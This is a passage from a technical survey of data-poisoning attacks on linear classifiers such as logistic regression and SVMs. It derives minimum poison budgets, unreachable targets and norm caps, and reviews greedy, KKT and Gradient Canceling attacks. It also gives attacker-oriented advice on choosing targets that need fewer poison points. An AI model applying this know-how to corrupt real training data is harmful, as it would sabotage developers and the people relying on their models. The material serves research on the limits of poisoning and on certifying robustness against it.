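The difference lies in where the poison goes. A margin of 1.28 under the weight −1 requires yx = −1.28, which is not far from the size of a clean example. Under the weight −0.1 it requires yx = −12.8. If the attacker has to keep |x| at or below 1, the largest margin available under −0.1 is 0.1, and each point contributes only 0.0475 instead of 0.2785. The best poison is then a clean example with its label flipped, and the ratio works out to e^(−w*) for every target in this table:

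| Target w* | Clean examples misclassified | Poison points, unlimited x | Poison points, \|x\| ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 607 |
| −0.0005 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| −0.1 | 1,000 | 189 | 1,106 |
| −1 | 1,000 | 2,626 | 2,719 |

In the second row, one example with yx of about −1,630 makes training return −0.0005, and the resulting model is wrong on all 1,000 clean examples. Knowing that the target −1 takes 2,626 points wouldn't protect a developer from this, because a lower bound for one target doesn't limit the damage an attacker can do with another.

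If the features are limited to |x| ≤ 1, however, every negative target needs at least 1,001 poison points, so the attacker has to outnumber the clean data to get a negative weight at all. The limit barely changes the number of points needed for the target −1, but it raises the number almost sixfold for −0.1 and a thousandfold for −0.0005, because the attacks that needed few points relied mostly on outliers.

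The hinge loss behaves similarly. With no limit on the size of x, a target of −1 takes 1,000 poison points and a target of −0.1 takes 100. With |x| at most 1, both targets take 1,000.

Lu and colleagues note that scale matters because less confident models are easier to reach by poisoning. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no prediction, but it changes the training loss and therefore τ. On MNIST, halving the weights of their logistic-regression target lowered its threshold from 1.15 to 0.54. These values are only indicative, because the paper used the two-class constant although MNIST has ten classes. With 3% poison, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy by 44 points when aimed at the halved target and by 23 points when aimed at the original. Since 3% is far below both thresholds, neither attack can be said to have reached its target, although both did substantial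 damage.

Liu and Zhu found the same dependence on scale in teaching. If the teacher cares only about which side of the boundary each input falls on, not the size of the weights, one example is enough for either classifier without a bias, because the teacher can choose a target with the same boundary and small enough weights.

### Limits on features, and the bias term

A constraint set affects the two halves of Theorem 2 differently. The lower bound still holds under any restriction, since fewer permitted examples can only make the attack harder. The bound improves if M, the largest margin that a permitted example can have under w*, is below 1.28, because the constant 0.2785 then falls to M/(1 + e^M). For images with pixel values between 0 and 1 and unrestricted labels, M is the larger of the sum of the positive weights and the sum of the absolute values of the negative weights.

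The construction is more fragile, because it places poison on the line through g and that line may leave the constraint set. Only the lower bound in Theorem 2 holds for any domain, bounded or not, although Lu and colleagues remark that the theorem itself does. Their more general theorem in the appendix explicitly requires the relocated points to be permitted.

An example with two features shows how large the gap can be. The first feature must lie between −5 and 5, and the second between −1 and 1. All 1,000 clean examples have yx = (−0.01, 1), and the target is w* = (1, 0). Then g = (0.005, −0.5025) and w*·g = 0.005, which gives a threshold of 1.8%, or 19 points. But the clean examples contribute −502.5 to the slope for the second weight, and each permitted point can offset at most 0.993, so the attacker needs at least 506 points. If the features were unbounded, 19 points would be enough,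 because the poison's second feature could lie far outside the range of the clean data.

A bias term imposes the same kind of restriction. Programmers often treat the bias as the weight on an extra feature that equals 1 in every example. If the learner adds that feature automatically, the attacker cannot change it and so usually cannot use the line through g.

This affects an example that Lu and colleagues use to explain scaling. The clean data has three points, at 1 and −1 with positive labels and at 0 with a negative label. Logistic regression returns a weight of 0 and a bias of ln 2, so it labels everything positive. Doubling the bias changes no predictions, but inducing the doubled model takes a poison set about two-thirds the size of the clean set. For the model with half the bias, the threshold is zero, and Lu and colleagues conclude that any positive ratio of poison to clean data is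 enough. But their construction gives the constant feature a value other than 1. If that feature is fixed at 1, each poison point can shift the slope of the loss with respect to the bias by at most 0.586, and the halved model needs a ratio of at least 14%.

### The same threshold from comparing losses

The threshold also follows from the loss-comparison bound of Suya and colleagues, although neither paper makes the connection. For logistic regression without a penalty, the derivation compares the target w* with a shrunken copy, w = (1 − s)w*, where s is small and positive.

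The advantage of the shrunken copy on the clean data is

A(w) = L(w*; clean) − L((1 − s)w*; clean) ≈ s·N·(w*·g)

since w*·g is the rate at which the average clean loss changes with scale. The most that one poison point can take away from this advantage is

B(w) = sup over t of [log(1 + e^(−(1−s)t)) − log(1 + e^(−t))]

where t is the example's margin under w*. For any fixed t and small s, the difference is about s·t/(1 + eᵗ), which suggests that B(w) is about 0.2785·s. The approximation has to hold for all margins at once, and it does. The difference equals the integral of t/(1 + e^(rt)) as r runs from 1 − s to 1. The integrand is (1/r) times a value of the function u/(1 + eᵘ), with u = rt, so it is at most 0.2785/(1 − s). Hence B(w) is at most 0.2785·s/(1 − s), while the margin t = 1.2785 shows that it is not much smaller. As s tends to zero,

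A(w)/B(w) → N·(w*·g)/0.2785

When w*·g is positive, this equals Nτ. When w*·g is zero or negative, the comparison gives no positive bound in the limit, which matches the maximum with zero in τ. Including the penalty in A and B gives the formula with C‖w*‖² above in the same way.

For the target −1 in the 1,000-point example, comparing with the all-zero model gives a minimum of about 895 poison points. Comparing with −0.5 raises the minimum to 1,802, and comparing with −0.9 raises it to 2,459. As the comparison model approaches −1, the minimum approaches 2,625.3, which rounds up to 2,626.

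When features are unlimited, B is finite only if the comparison model is a scaled-down copy of the target. For any other comparison model, B is infinite and the bound drops to zero, as the previous section explained. Using a scaled-down copy, the bound shows that an attacker with unlimited features still needs 2,626 points to get −1.

Comparing w* only with shrunken copies of itself also avoids the search problem that kept Suya and colleagues from reporting lower bounds for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues also note that the bound may be hard to compute for logistic regression. The loss difference between w* and a shrunken copy depends only on the margin under w*, so a search over one variable finds its maximum. The resulting bound is valid for any constraint set.

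With limited features, though, other directions can give much better bounds. In the two-feature case above, shrinking the target gives a lower bound of 19 poison points, while changing only its second weight very slightly gives 506.

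## Which target models can no amount of poison produce?

If the attacker can use any features and training does not penalise large weights, every target has a finite threshold under the hinge and logistic losses, though it may be far above 100%. Some targets become unreachable at any budget if the attacker can add only certain examples, if training penalises large weights, or if the loss has an unusual shape.

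### When no dataset balances at the target

As the poisoning ratio ρ grows, the average gradient that the poison has to supply, −g/ρ, shrinks towards zero. The clean data matter less, and success increasingly depends on whether the permitted examples alone can have zero average gradient at w*. Lu and colleagues conclude from their Theorem 1 that if no permitted distribution of examples meets this condition, poisoning fails at every budget. If no distribution of any examples meets it, no training set can yield w*. In the limit of large ρ, the attacker supplies the whole training set. Lu and colleagues connect this case with "unlearnable examples", data altered throughout to protect it from use in training.

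Requiring the attacker to label every added point correctly can make every target unreachable. In the earlier logistic regression with one weight and 1,000 clean examples at yx = 1, this rule makes yx positive for the poison too. Each example then contributes the gradient −yx/(1 + exp(w·yx)), which is negative for every weight w. The gradients can't sum to zero, however many correctly labelled points the attacker adds, so no finite weight solves the training problem.

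Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker may also add examples distributed like the clean ones, so any mixture of clean data and poison whose average gradient at w* is zero is itself a distribution the attacker may use. Without that assumption, their conclusion can fail. Suppose 100 clean numbers average −1 and the attacker can add only numbers between 0 and 1. No set of numbers in that range has mean −0.1, but adding 82 of them that sum to 81.8 brings the mean of all 182 to −0.1.

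The converse can fail too, since a model may be attainable but unreachable once the clean data are included. The target mean of 1 in the first section is an example, because no number the attacker could add had a negative gradient there to cancel the clean data's gradient. If permitted poison can produce a short average gradient in every direction, some finite ratio is enough.

### A penalty limits the size of the weights

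Suppose training minimises the average loss plus ½C‖w‖², with no bias term. If it returns w*, then on the combined training data

(average loss gradient) + C·w* = 0

Taking the inner product with w* gives

(average of t·l′(t)) + C‖w*‖² = 0

where t is an example's margin under w* and l′ is the slope of the loss. For the hinge loss, t·l′(t) is never below −1, and for the logistic loss it is never below −0.2785. The average cannot be lower than the lowest value, so

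C‖w*‖² ≤ 1 for the hinge loss

C‖w*‖² ≤ 0.2785 for the logistic loss

At C = 0.01, the norm of the weights can therefore be at most 10 for an SVM and 5.28 for logistic regression. These caps hold for any training set, however much of it is poison. The constants are the same as in the poisoning thresholds, because both calculations depend on how strongly one example can push the weights outward.

| Loss | Limit on C‖w*‖² | Largest norm at C = 0.01 | Largest norm at C = 0.1 |
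|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | 10 | 3.16 |
| Exponential | 0.368 | 6.07 | 1.92 |
| Logistic | 0.2785 | 5.28 | 1.67 |
| Square, labels ±1 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.58 |
| Square, unlimited labels | none | none | none |

If features are unlimited, every vector within the cap is attainable. For an SVM, training on the single example x = C·w* with label +1 is enough. Its margin is C‖w*‖², which is at most 1, so its loss has gradient −C·w*, which cancels the gradient of the penalty. For logistic regression, the example points in the direction of w* and has a margin t that satisfies t/(1 + eᵗ) = C‖w*‖².

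Poisoning can produce a model exactly at the logistic cap only if every training example has a margin of 1.28. Real clean data almost never meet this condition, so poison can bring the model close to such a target but cannot reach it exactly.

When features are limited, some vectors inside the cap may also be unattainable. If a pixel is zero in every permitted image, the loss doesn't depend on that pixel's weight, so any positive penalty brings the weight to zero. No amount of poison can then produce a target with a nonzero weight for that pixel.

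Many learners add a bias and leave it out of the penalty. The cap on w* stays the same, but the bias has no cap. The cap on w* doesn't change because the derivative of the loss with respect to the bias is zero at a minimum of the objective, so including the bias in the inner product adds nothing to the sum.

### How much poison a penalised logistic regression requires

For targets inside the cap, the penalty raises the amount of poison required. Lu and colleagues give no formula for the penalised case, but projecting the balance equation onto w*, as in the previous section, gives

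w*·g + (1 + ρ)·C‖w*‖² ≤ 0.2785·ρ

or, solved for ρ,

ρ ≥ (w*·g + C‖w*‖²) / (0.2785 − C‖w*‖²)

provided the denominator is positive. If the denominator is negative, no ratio works. The clean data cannot rescue such a target, because w*·g is itself at least −0.2785 and the numerator is therefore positive.

With unlimited features, this requirement on the ratio is sufficient as well as necessary. The construction from the unpenalised case still works if the poison lies on the line through h = g + (1 + ρ)·C·w* instead of the line through g. If the numerator is zero or negative, any positive ratio is enough.

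In the example with 1,000 clean points and a target of −1, w*·g is 0.731 and ‖w*‖² is 1. The number of poison points then depends on C as follows.

| C | Fewest poison points for w* = −1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,626 |
| 0.01 | 2,761 |
| 0.1 | 4,657 |
| 0.2 | 11,866 |
| 0.27 | 118,265 |
| 0.28 | no finite number |

A light penalty hardly changes the number of poison points the attacker needs. When the target model is close to the cap, the penalty that comes with each poison point cancels almost all of its outward push, so the attacker needs a very large number of them.

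### Teaching a learner from scratch

Liu and Zhu's teaching problem is the case with no clean data. They define a model's teaching dimension as the smallest number of examples that makes the learner return exactly that model. The teaching dimension is infinite if no finite training set works.

Earlier work on teaching mostly considered a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with the data. For such a learner, every target can be unreachable. Suppose the learner has to find the cut-off on the real line above which the label is +1. Any finite set of examples leaves a gap between the closest negative and positive points, and every cut-off in that gap remains possible. An SVM returns the middle of the gap, so two examples, one on each side of the target cut-off and equally far from it, are enough to teach the target.

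Liu and Zhu add a fixed penalty ½K‖w‖² to the total loss rather than the average. With n training examples, this is equivalent to adding a penalty with weight C = K/n to the average loss, so the penalty weakens relative to the loss as the dataset grows. Substituting K/n for C in the cap on the norm gives the earlier minimum counts of K‖w*‖² for the hinge loss and K‖w*‖²/0.2785 for the logistic loss.

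For K = 1 and ‖w*‖² = 10, the teacher needs 10 examples for an SVM and 36 for logistic regression. Liu and Zhu show that these numbers are enough. For the SVM, the teacher can use ten copies of x = w*/10 with a positive label, each with a margin of 1. For logistic regression, it can use 36 identical examples, each with a margin of about 1.20.

The same substitution changes what an attacker can do. With a fixed K, a logistic-regression target requires

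m ≥ (N·(w*·g) + K‖w*‖²) / 0.2785

poison points, which is finite for every target. Setting N to zero gives Liu and Zhu's count before rounding. In the 1,000-point example, K = 280 and C = 0.28 give the same objective on the clean data alone. If the developer keeps C at 0.28 as data arrive, the target −1 is unreachable. If the developer keeps K at 280, it takes 3,631 points. Training software uses both conventions, so whether a norm cap exists at all can depend on a detail that looks like bookkeeping.

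For ridge regression, Liu and Zhu use a single example with x = a·w*, where a is any nonzero number, and a label that exceeds the target model's prediction by K/a. At w*, the gradient of the prediction error then exactly cancels the gradient of the penalty. If the model has an unpenalised bias and w* is nonzero, ridge regression needs two examples.

For classifiers with an unpenalised bias, Liu and Zhu's construction uses equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so its total is always even. Their lower bound can be one less than that total, and they leave the gap open. For the SVM, the even number is the true minimum. Each example has a slope of at most 1, and the bias requires the slopes of the positive examples to add up to the same total as those of the negative ones. With five positive examples and four negative ones, each total is at most 4, so the nine examples can counteract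 no more penalty than eight could. Logistic regression can need fewer examples than the construction uses. When K‖w*‖² = 0.7, the construction uses four, but one positive and two negative examples are enough.

Liu and Zhu also require the target to be the only solution. If nothing penalises the weights, this takes at least as many examples as weights, because with fewer, the weights can change in some direction without changing any example's score. Lu and colleagues' definition of reachability requires only a zero gradient at the target, so a reachable target may be one of many solutions training could return.

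### Testing attainability with a rival model

Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if some training set makes it the minimiser of the average loss plus C·R(w). Their attack has a convergence guarantee only for attainable targets. Their Lemma 1 states a condition that such a model must satisfy. If w₁ is attainable and w₂ has a smaller penalty, then

sup over (x, y) of [ℓ(w₂; x, y) − ℓ(w₁; x, y)] > C·(R(w₁) − R(w₂))

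To prove the lemma, Suya and colleagues take a dataset on which w₁ is the only minimiser. Since w₂ has a smaller penalty but a higher objective, its average loss must exceed that of w₁ by more than the difference in penalties. The loss gap must then be that large on at least one example. They state the lemma for two attainable models, but the proof only requires w₁ to be attainable, so w₂ can be any vector.

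The lemma therefore shows that a target is unattainable if some rival has a smaller penalty and a loss that is never much higher than the target's. In the loss-comparison bound, such a rival makes B(w) zero or negative.

In the Adult census dataset, for example, Suya and colleagues encode each categorical attribute as a group of features, one per category, with a 1 for the person's category and 0 for the rest. Suppose there are two attributes with two categories each, and the attacker can add only valid records. The target has weights (1, 3) for the first attribute and (0, 0) for the second. A second model with weights (0, 2) and (1, 1) gives every valid record the same score as the target does, but its penalty R is 3 instead of 5. Because the two models always have the same loss and the second has a smaller penalty, no set of valid records can make training return the target for any positive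 C.

For convex losses, a rival of this kind is essentially the only obstacle to producing the target w*. The earlier minimax argument for the loss-comparison bound also applies without clean data. It shows that if the constraint set is compact, the loss is continuous and no rival makes B(w) negative, then some weighting of permitted examples makes w* a minimiser.

The norm caps follow from comparing w* with a slightly shrunken copy of itself. Comparing w* with the all-zero model gives only the weaker limit R ≤ 1/C, which Suya and colleagues use for SVMs in their lower bound for models near a target. At C = 0.01, the weaker limit allows norms up to 14.1 instead of 10. The tighter cap halves the penalty term in their lower bound, but the bound is still not useful for their MNIST 1–7 targets.

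The cap also appears in their convergence guarantee. After T poison points, the guaranteed distance from the target is proportional to 1/(T·γ), apart from a factor that grows at most logarithmically with T. For an SVM with unlimited features, they show that the constant γ is at least 1 − C‖w*‖². The guarantee therefore weakens as the target approaches the cap, where this lower bound is zero.

Their general proof that γ is positive has a gap at that point. The proof takes the infimum of ratios that all exceed C and concludes that the infimum also exceeds C. But the infimum can equal C, and it does for an SVM target at the cap. The attack still approaches such a target if features are bounded, because B(w) is at least ½C‖w − w*‖². The guaranteed distance then shrinks more slowly, as the square root of (log T)/T instead of (log T)/T.

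Suya and colleagues avoid unattainable targets by training a model to create each target. They flip the labels of clean examples that have a high loss, add repeated copies of the flipped examples to the clean set, and train on the result. If this training uses the same penalty as the developer's, the target is reachable as well as attainable, because the flipped copies are a poison set that produces it. Lu and colleagues take most of their targets from a method that overwrites a model's weights directly, so some of these targets may be impossible to produce with any training set.

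### A loss that allows all or nothing

Some losses leave targets unreachable even with unlimited features and no penalty. Lu and colleagues give a smoothed version of the perceptron loss as an example. In terms of the margin t, it is

l(t) = 0 for t ≥ 0

l(t) = exp(1/t) for t between −½ and 0

l(t) = −(4t + 1)·e⁻² for t ≤ −½

A correctly classified example has zero loss however small its margin, so larger weights never reduce its loss. The loss on a misclassified example always falls as the weights shrink. The product t·l′(t) is therefore zero or positive for every example, clean or poison.

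If the target misclassifies any clean example, w*·g is positive, and no poison can contribute the negative amount needed to cancel it, so the target is unreachable at every poisoned share below 100%. If the target classifies every clean example correctly, its clean loss and gradient are already zero, so it is reachable with any amount of poison, including none.

With this loss, poison could never produce a model that makes mistakes on the clean data, but Lu and colleagues doubt that the loss would be sensible in practice. Its slope at a margin of zero is zero, so it isn't calibrated, which means that minimising it isn't guaranteed to lead towards correct classification. The all-zero model is a perfect solution for every dataset, because it makes every margin zero and every loss zero. Adding a penalty makes things worse, since the all-zero model is then the only solution.

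A differentiable margin loss can be calibrated only if its slope at zero is negative. Increasing a small positive margin then still lowers the loss, so correctly classified poison can push the weights outward. Lu and colleagues note that for such losses, the threshold for the poisoned share is usually strictly between 0 and 1.

### The same predictions from a different vector

Proving that a weight vector is unreachable does not rule out its predictions. Without a bias, scaling the weights changes no predicted label, so the attacker can replace a target outside the norm cap with a shorter one. At C = 0.28, the target −1 in the 1,000-point example is just outside the cap, but other negative weights also misclassify every clean example:

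| Target w* | Fewest poison points at C = 0.28, unlimited x |
|---|---|
| −1 | no finite number |
| −0.99 | about 247,000 |
| −0.5 | 1,829 |
| −0.01 | 19 |

The attack with 19 points relies on extreme outliers. If |x| cannot exceed 1, the target −0.01 is still reachable but requires 1,022 points.

Scaling down also works for Liu and Zhu's teacher, who can teach a decision boundary with one example, or two if the learner has an unpenalised bias. The norm cap therefore doesn't rule out any decision boundary when features are unlimited.

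The cap does limit the model's confidence. With a weight of −1, logistic regression gives the wrong label of each clean example a probability of 73%, compared with 50.25% for a weight of −0.01. An attacker who only wants wrong labels does equally well with −0.01. But the two models have different effects if the developer uses the probabilities themselves, for instance to set a price or to send uncertain cases to a person.

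This difference also matters for Suya and colleagues' measure of closeness, which compares losses rather than labels. The models −1 and −0.01 predict the same label for every nonzero input, but their losses on a clean example are 1.31 and 0.70. An attack that produced −0.01 would therefore miss the target −1 by this measure. In the census example, the unattainable target and its rival have the same loss on every valid record, so the distance between them is zero. An attacker who induces the rival gets the same probabilities and labels as the target would give.

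## How close do known attacks on linear classifiers come to the minimum?

If an attack uses barely more poison points than the lower bound for the model it produces, no other attack can produce that model with far fewer points. In 2021, Suya and colleagues applied this check to support vector machines on three datasets. On the Adult census dataset, their attack used close to the minimum number of points. On the image datasets MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, it used up to about twice as many points as the bound. The attack may use more points than necessary, or the bound may be below the true minimum.

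### How the check works

An attack rarely produces exactly its target model w*. After the attack adds m poison points, training returns a nearby model w′, which may need more or fewer points than w*. The check therefore uses the minimum number of points needed to produce w′ rather than w*. That minimum is at most m, since the attack produced w′ with m points, and at least the loss-comparison lower bound for w′.

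Suya and colleagues found comparison models by running their attack a second time with w′ as the target and keeping the highest bound from its intermediate classifiers. This takes little extra computation because the attack already searches for the largest loss difference, the part of the bound's denominator that is hard to compute.

### The greedy attack and the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues' attack is greedy: it picks one poison point at a time without planning ahead. It trains a classifier on the current data, finds the permitted example on which that classifier's loss most exceeds the target model's loss, adds that example and repeats. The attack stops when the largest loss difference falls below a tolerance, which for SVMs was 0.01 on Adult, 0.1 on MNIST 1–7 and 2.0 on Dogfish. The attacker doesn't have to choose the number of points in advance, but retraining after each one is slow.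 On MNIST 1–7, adding two copies at a time roughly halved the running time and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* introduces the KKT attack, named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which extend the zero-gradient test for a minimum to problems with constraints. The attacker first looks for "decoy parameters", a model with high test error but low training error. The attacker then solves for a fixed number of poison points whose gradients cancel the clean data's gradient at the decoy parameters. This search has few unknowns because it needs only two distinct examples, and it is convex for the hinge loss.

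Suya and colleagues gave the greedy attack and the KKT attack the same targets and the same numbers of points, and the greedy attack ended closer to the target every time. On the first Adult cluster, its remaining distance was less than 2% of the KKT attack's, measured by either loss or weights. The KKT attack was also erratic. It reduced accuracy on that cluster to 1.1% with 80% of the points, but only to 15.4% with all of them. Suya and colleagues suggest that the KKT attack fails because it tries to match the target exactly, even when there are too few points for an exact match to exist.

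### The support vector machine results

The table compares the number of poisoning points the greedy attack used with the lower bound for the model it produced. The target models for Adult misclassify everyone in one cluster of low-income people, and those for the image datasets have roughly the stated test error. All figures are averages over four runs.

| Dataset (clean training points) | Target | Points used | Lower bound | Bound as share of points used |
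|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (15,682) | First cluster | 1,866 | 1,667 | 89% |
| | Second cluster | 2,097 | 1,831 | 87% |
| | Third cluster | 2,163 | 1,863 | 86% |
| MNIST 1–7 (13,007) | 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 50% |
| | 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 71% |
| | 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 79% |
| Dogfish (1,800) | 10% error | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| | 20% error | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| | 30% error | 169 | 83 | 49% |

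On the first Adult cluster, a perfect attack could use at most 199 fewer poison points than the 1,866 used. For the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, it might use as many as 863 fewer than the 1,737 used.

Suya and colleagues repeated the check on MNIST 1–7 for the models that the KKT attack had produced with the same numbers of points. The lower bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, or 49%, 74% and 81% of the points used. The KKT and greedy attacks produced different models, so the bounds for one attack's models don't apply to the other's. But the gaps are similar, which means they aren't specific to the greedy attack's models.

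The budgets were larger than in most poisoning research. The three MNIST 1–7 attacks added poison points equal to 13%, 42% and 48% of the clean set, while the paper that introduced the KKT attack considered at most 3%. The Dogfish attacks added between 2% and 9%.

### Wasteful attacks or a loose bound?

Suya and colleagues call their attack nearly optimal on Adult and think that better attacks probably exist for the two image datasets. Their conclusion about Adult is safe, but the one about the image datasets is uncertain because a wide gap can also come from a loose lower bound.

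A greedy attack can use more points than necessary. Suppose the learner returns the mean of points in a plane, all 100 clean points lie at (0, 0), and the target is (0.2, 0). The attacker may add copies of three points: (1, 0), (1.1, 5) and (0, −5). The attacker can reach the target by adding 25 copies of (1, 0) alone.

For this learner, the greedy rule picks the permitted point that lies farthest in the direction from the current mean to the target. That direction is initially rightward, so the attack adds (1.1, 5), which is slightly farther right than (1, 0). This also pulls the mean upwards, so the attack next adds (0, −5) to undo the vertical shift. It then repeats this pair. After 58 additions the mean is (0.202, 0), but 26 copies of (1, 0) would have moved it farther right. The best lower bound computed from the models along the way is about 22. Most of the gap between 22 and 58 therefore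 comes from points the attack didn't need, although the bound is also slightly loose.

The attack's convergence guarantee doesn't rule this out, because the distance it allows may be well above what the best attack would achieve.

A loose bound can produce the same kind of gap. In the earlier two-feature logistic regression, one direction of comparison gave a lower bound of 19 points and another gave 506. If the search had missed the second direction, an attack that used 510 points would have seemed to use far more than necessary.

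Suya and colleagues took all their comparison models from the attack's path. As explained earlier, moving these models straight towards w′ might have raised the bound. The second run stopped once it came within the tolerance of w′, so its comparison models were all about that far from w′ or farther. The tolerance was smallest on Adult, where the bound is tightest, and largest on Dogfish, where it is loosest. A tolerance of 2.0 is large for the hinge loss, which is only 1 for an example on the decision boundary.

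The datasets also differ in their number of features. Adult has 57 (53 of them binary), MNIST 1–7 has 784, and Dogfish has 2,048. More features make it harder to find a good comparison model, but they also give a greedy attack more ways to choose poorly, so this fits either explanation. Neither the tolerance nor the number of features can fully explain the differences, because both are the same for all three MNIST 1–7 targets, yet the bound ranges from 50% to 79% of the points used.

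For the hinge loss, a direct calculation could settle the question, though Suya and colleagues did not attempt it. A poison image x with a margin below 1 contributes −x to the gradient if it is labelled positive and +x if it is labelled negative. The balance equation therefore depends on the poison only through the sum of its positive images and the sum of its negative images. Each pixel of a sum must lie between 0 and the number of images in that sum, and the total margin of those images can be at most that number. These conditions are all linear, so finding the smallest number of images is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

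For MNIST 1–7, the program has about 1,570 unknowns: 784 pixels for each of the two sums, plus the two counts. Each clean image with a margin of exactly 1 adds another unknown, because its gradient can take a range of values, and a bias adds one more equation. The program allows fractional counts, so its answer is the true minimum up to rounding. For the 5% target, an answer near 874 would confirm that the attack used more poison than it needed, while an answer near 1,737 would mean that the bound was loose.

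### The choice of target can matter more than the gap

An attack that reaches its final model with the fewest possible points may still use far more than its goal requires. On the second Adult cluster, the greedy attack had reduced accuracy to 0.7% with 60% of its points, about 1,258, while the lower bound for its final model is 1,831. The remaining points mostly moved the classifier closer to a particular target model, although almost everyone in the cluster was already misclassified.

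Suya and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing targets for an SVM on MNIST 1–7, both using the label-flipping procedure described earlier. The original method uses the clean model to find high-loss examples, while the improved method updates that model as it goes. The improved method produced targets with similar test accuracy but lower loss on the clean data, and the greedy attack needed far fewer poison points to get within 0.1 of them.

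| Intended error | Target accuracy, original / improved | Total clean loss, original / improved | Poison points, original / improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.0% / 94.9% | 2,255 / 1,767 | 2,170 / 1,340 |
| 10% | 88.8% / 88.9% | 4,941 / 3,233 | 5,810 / 2,432 |
| 15% | 83.3% / 84.5% | 5,428 / 4,642 | 6,762 / 3,206 |

The counts for the original targets are somewhat higher than in the main results, although the stated tolerance is the same. At 10% error, the attack used 2,432 points to reach the improved target, while the minimum for the model in the main results was 3,850. At 15% error, it used 3,206, compared with a minimum of 4,904. These counts don't contradict the minimums, which apply only to the models in the main results. Changing the target saved more points than a perfect attack on the original model could have saved.

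This fits the bound, whose numerator grows with the target's loss on the clean data. An attacker who wants 10% error should look for a model that misclassifies that 10% and fits the rest of the clean data as well as possible. Suya and colleagues chose their targets by a heuristic, so other targets may need fewer poison points.

### Testing the logistic-regression threshold

Suya and colleagues also attacked logistic regression. Their greedy attack used between 756 and 3,907 poison points on MNIST 1–7, and between 62 and 181 on Dogfish. The KKT attack did little damage with the same numbers of points because its search is no longer convex for this loss. On MNIST 1–7, it left accuracy at about 97% for all three targets, while the greedy attack reduced it to between 87.1% and 95.2%. Suya and colleagues gave no lower bounds for these models because their search for the largest loss difference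 was only approximate.

Using the transition threshold τ avoids that search. In 2023, Lu and colleagues tested it by choosing target models, computing τ for each and attacking with poisoning ratios above and below it.

The Gradient Canceling attack refines the KKT attack. It starts with a random sample of the clean data as the poison set, keeps the labels fixed, and adjusts the features by gradient descent to make the combined gradient of the clean and poison data at the target as small as possible. If the features have limits, the attack moves the points back inside them after each step. Unlike the greedy attack, it doesn't retrain the classifier between steps, so each step takes little compute, but the attacker has to choose the number of poison points in advance.

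In the simplest test, Lu and colleagues repeated each of the four input points of the logical OR function 50 times with a little noise, giving 200 examples. Logistic regression classified the clean data perfectly. The targets were pairs of weights that got every example wrong. Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy to 0% when the poisoning ratio was at least τ, but not when it was lower. The gradient left over at the target also shrank clearly once the ratio passed τ.

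Accuracy drops at τ, but τ applies only to that exact target. An attacker who aimed for the same weights scaled down could get 0% accuracy with less poison.

A smaller test on the three-point dataset described earlier came closer to the threshold. The target has a weight of 0 and twice the bias of the clean model, which puts its threshold at about 0.67. Gradient Canceling failed at a ratio of 0.52 with every learning rate that Lu and colleagues tried. They then divided the target by 1.1, which lowered the threshold to 0.51, and the attack succeeded immediately at the same ratio.

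This result still holds if the attacker cannot change the constant feature that represents the bias. With that feature fixed at 1, the thresholds are 0.667 and 0.509. The first target gives every positively labelled example a margin of 1.39, and the second gives a margin of 1.26. Both are close to 1.28, the margin at which a point has its greatest effect.

Lu and colleagues ran two larger binary tests, one on 1,000 synthetic examples with ten features and one on MNIST 1–7. On the synthetic data, once the ratio passed τ, Gradient Canceling did about as much damage as overwriting the weights directly. On MNIST 1–7 they measured only the remaining gradient, which followed a similar pattern. They add that as the number of features grows, τ increasingly underestimates how much poison the attack needs, which they think is largely because the attack has more trouble converging.

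Lu and colleagues' theorem supports this explanation when feature values are unlimited and the model has no bias, because its formula gives a working poison set at the threshold τ for any number of features. In that case, any shortfall above τ is a failure of the search. Gradient Canceling does not use the formula, and in their least-squares experiment, Lu and colleagues noticed that its poison points did not always lie on the line where the formula would put them. If the poison must consist of valid images, however, the true minimum may be higher than τ.

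Lu and colleagues also suggest using τ to judge other attacks. An attacker would compute the threshold for the model that an attack produced and compare it with the amount of poison used, much as Suya and colleagues did for SVMs. This could supply the missing lower bounds for the logistic-regression attacks on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, but those bounds could be loose when features are limited.

### Exact answers for small problems

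Recent research on provably optimal poisoning has mostly studied how much damage a fixed amount of poison can do, rather than how little is needed to produce a fixed target model. Fixing the target makes the problem much easier because the clean gradient becomes a constant. When the attacker can choose any model, each change to the poison changes the trained model, and the search must account for this.

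*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) shows that finding an optimal attack can be hard even for a simple learner. The attacker chooses both numerical and categorical features to make a ridge regression as inaccurate as possible. Commercial solvers such as Gurobi could find the optimal attack only for problems with one poison sample and at most two features of each type. For larger problems, the paper adds poison samples one after another instead of optimising them all together. This produces valid attacks but cannot prove that they are optimal.

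*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* takes a similar approach to logistic regression with a penalty. It derives limits on the trained weights and uses them in a branch-and-bound search, which repeatedly splits the range of possible solutions and discards parts that cannot contain the best one. Without such limits, solvers can perform very poorly. In earlier work on ridge regression, however, tighter limits were still enough only for toy examples.

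*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers linear SVMs and linear regression. In one experiment, it finds the worst attack on a regression model for the Diabetes dataset when the attacker can shift 50 training labels by up to 0.5 each. In another, it finds optimal label flips on Halfmoons, in one case with five flips. Both attackers change existing labels instead of adding points, so the results cannot be compared with the 2021 counts.

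The solver keeps the best attack found so far and a limit on what any attack could achieve, and it stops when the two meet. A gap between them can come from a weak attack or a loose limit, and the experiments separate these causes. Tightening the mathematical description of the problem made the limit improve faster but hardly changed the attacks. In those cases, proving that an attack was optimal was harder than finding a good one.

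Other recent papers use bounds to compare how vulnerable individual test points are. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes upper and lower bounds on the number of label changes needed to make the classifier misclassify one test point. Xu and colleagues construct a model that misclassifies a chosen test point and use τ for that model to estimate how hard the point is to attack. As with the SVM targets, a different model that makes the same mistake may take less poison to reach.

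## What do the bounds say about many-class models and neural networks?

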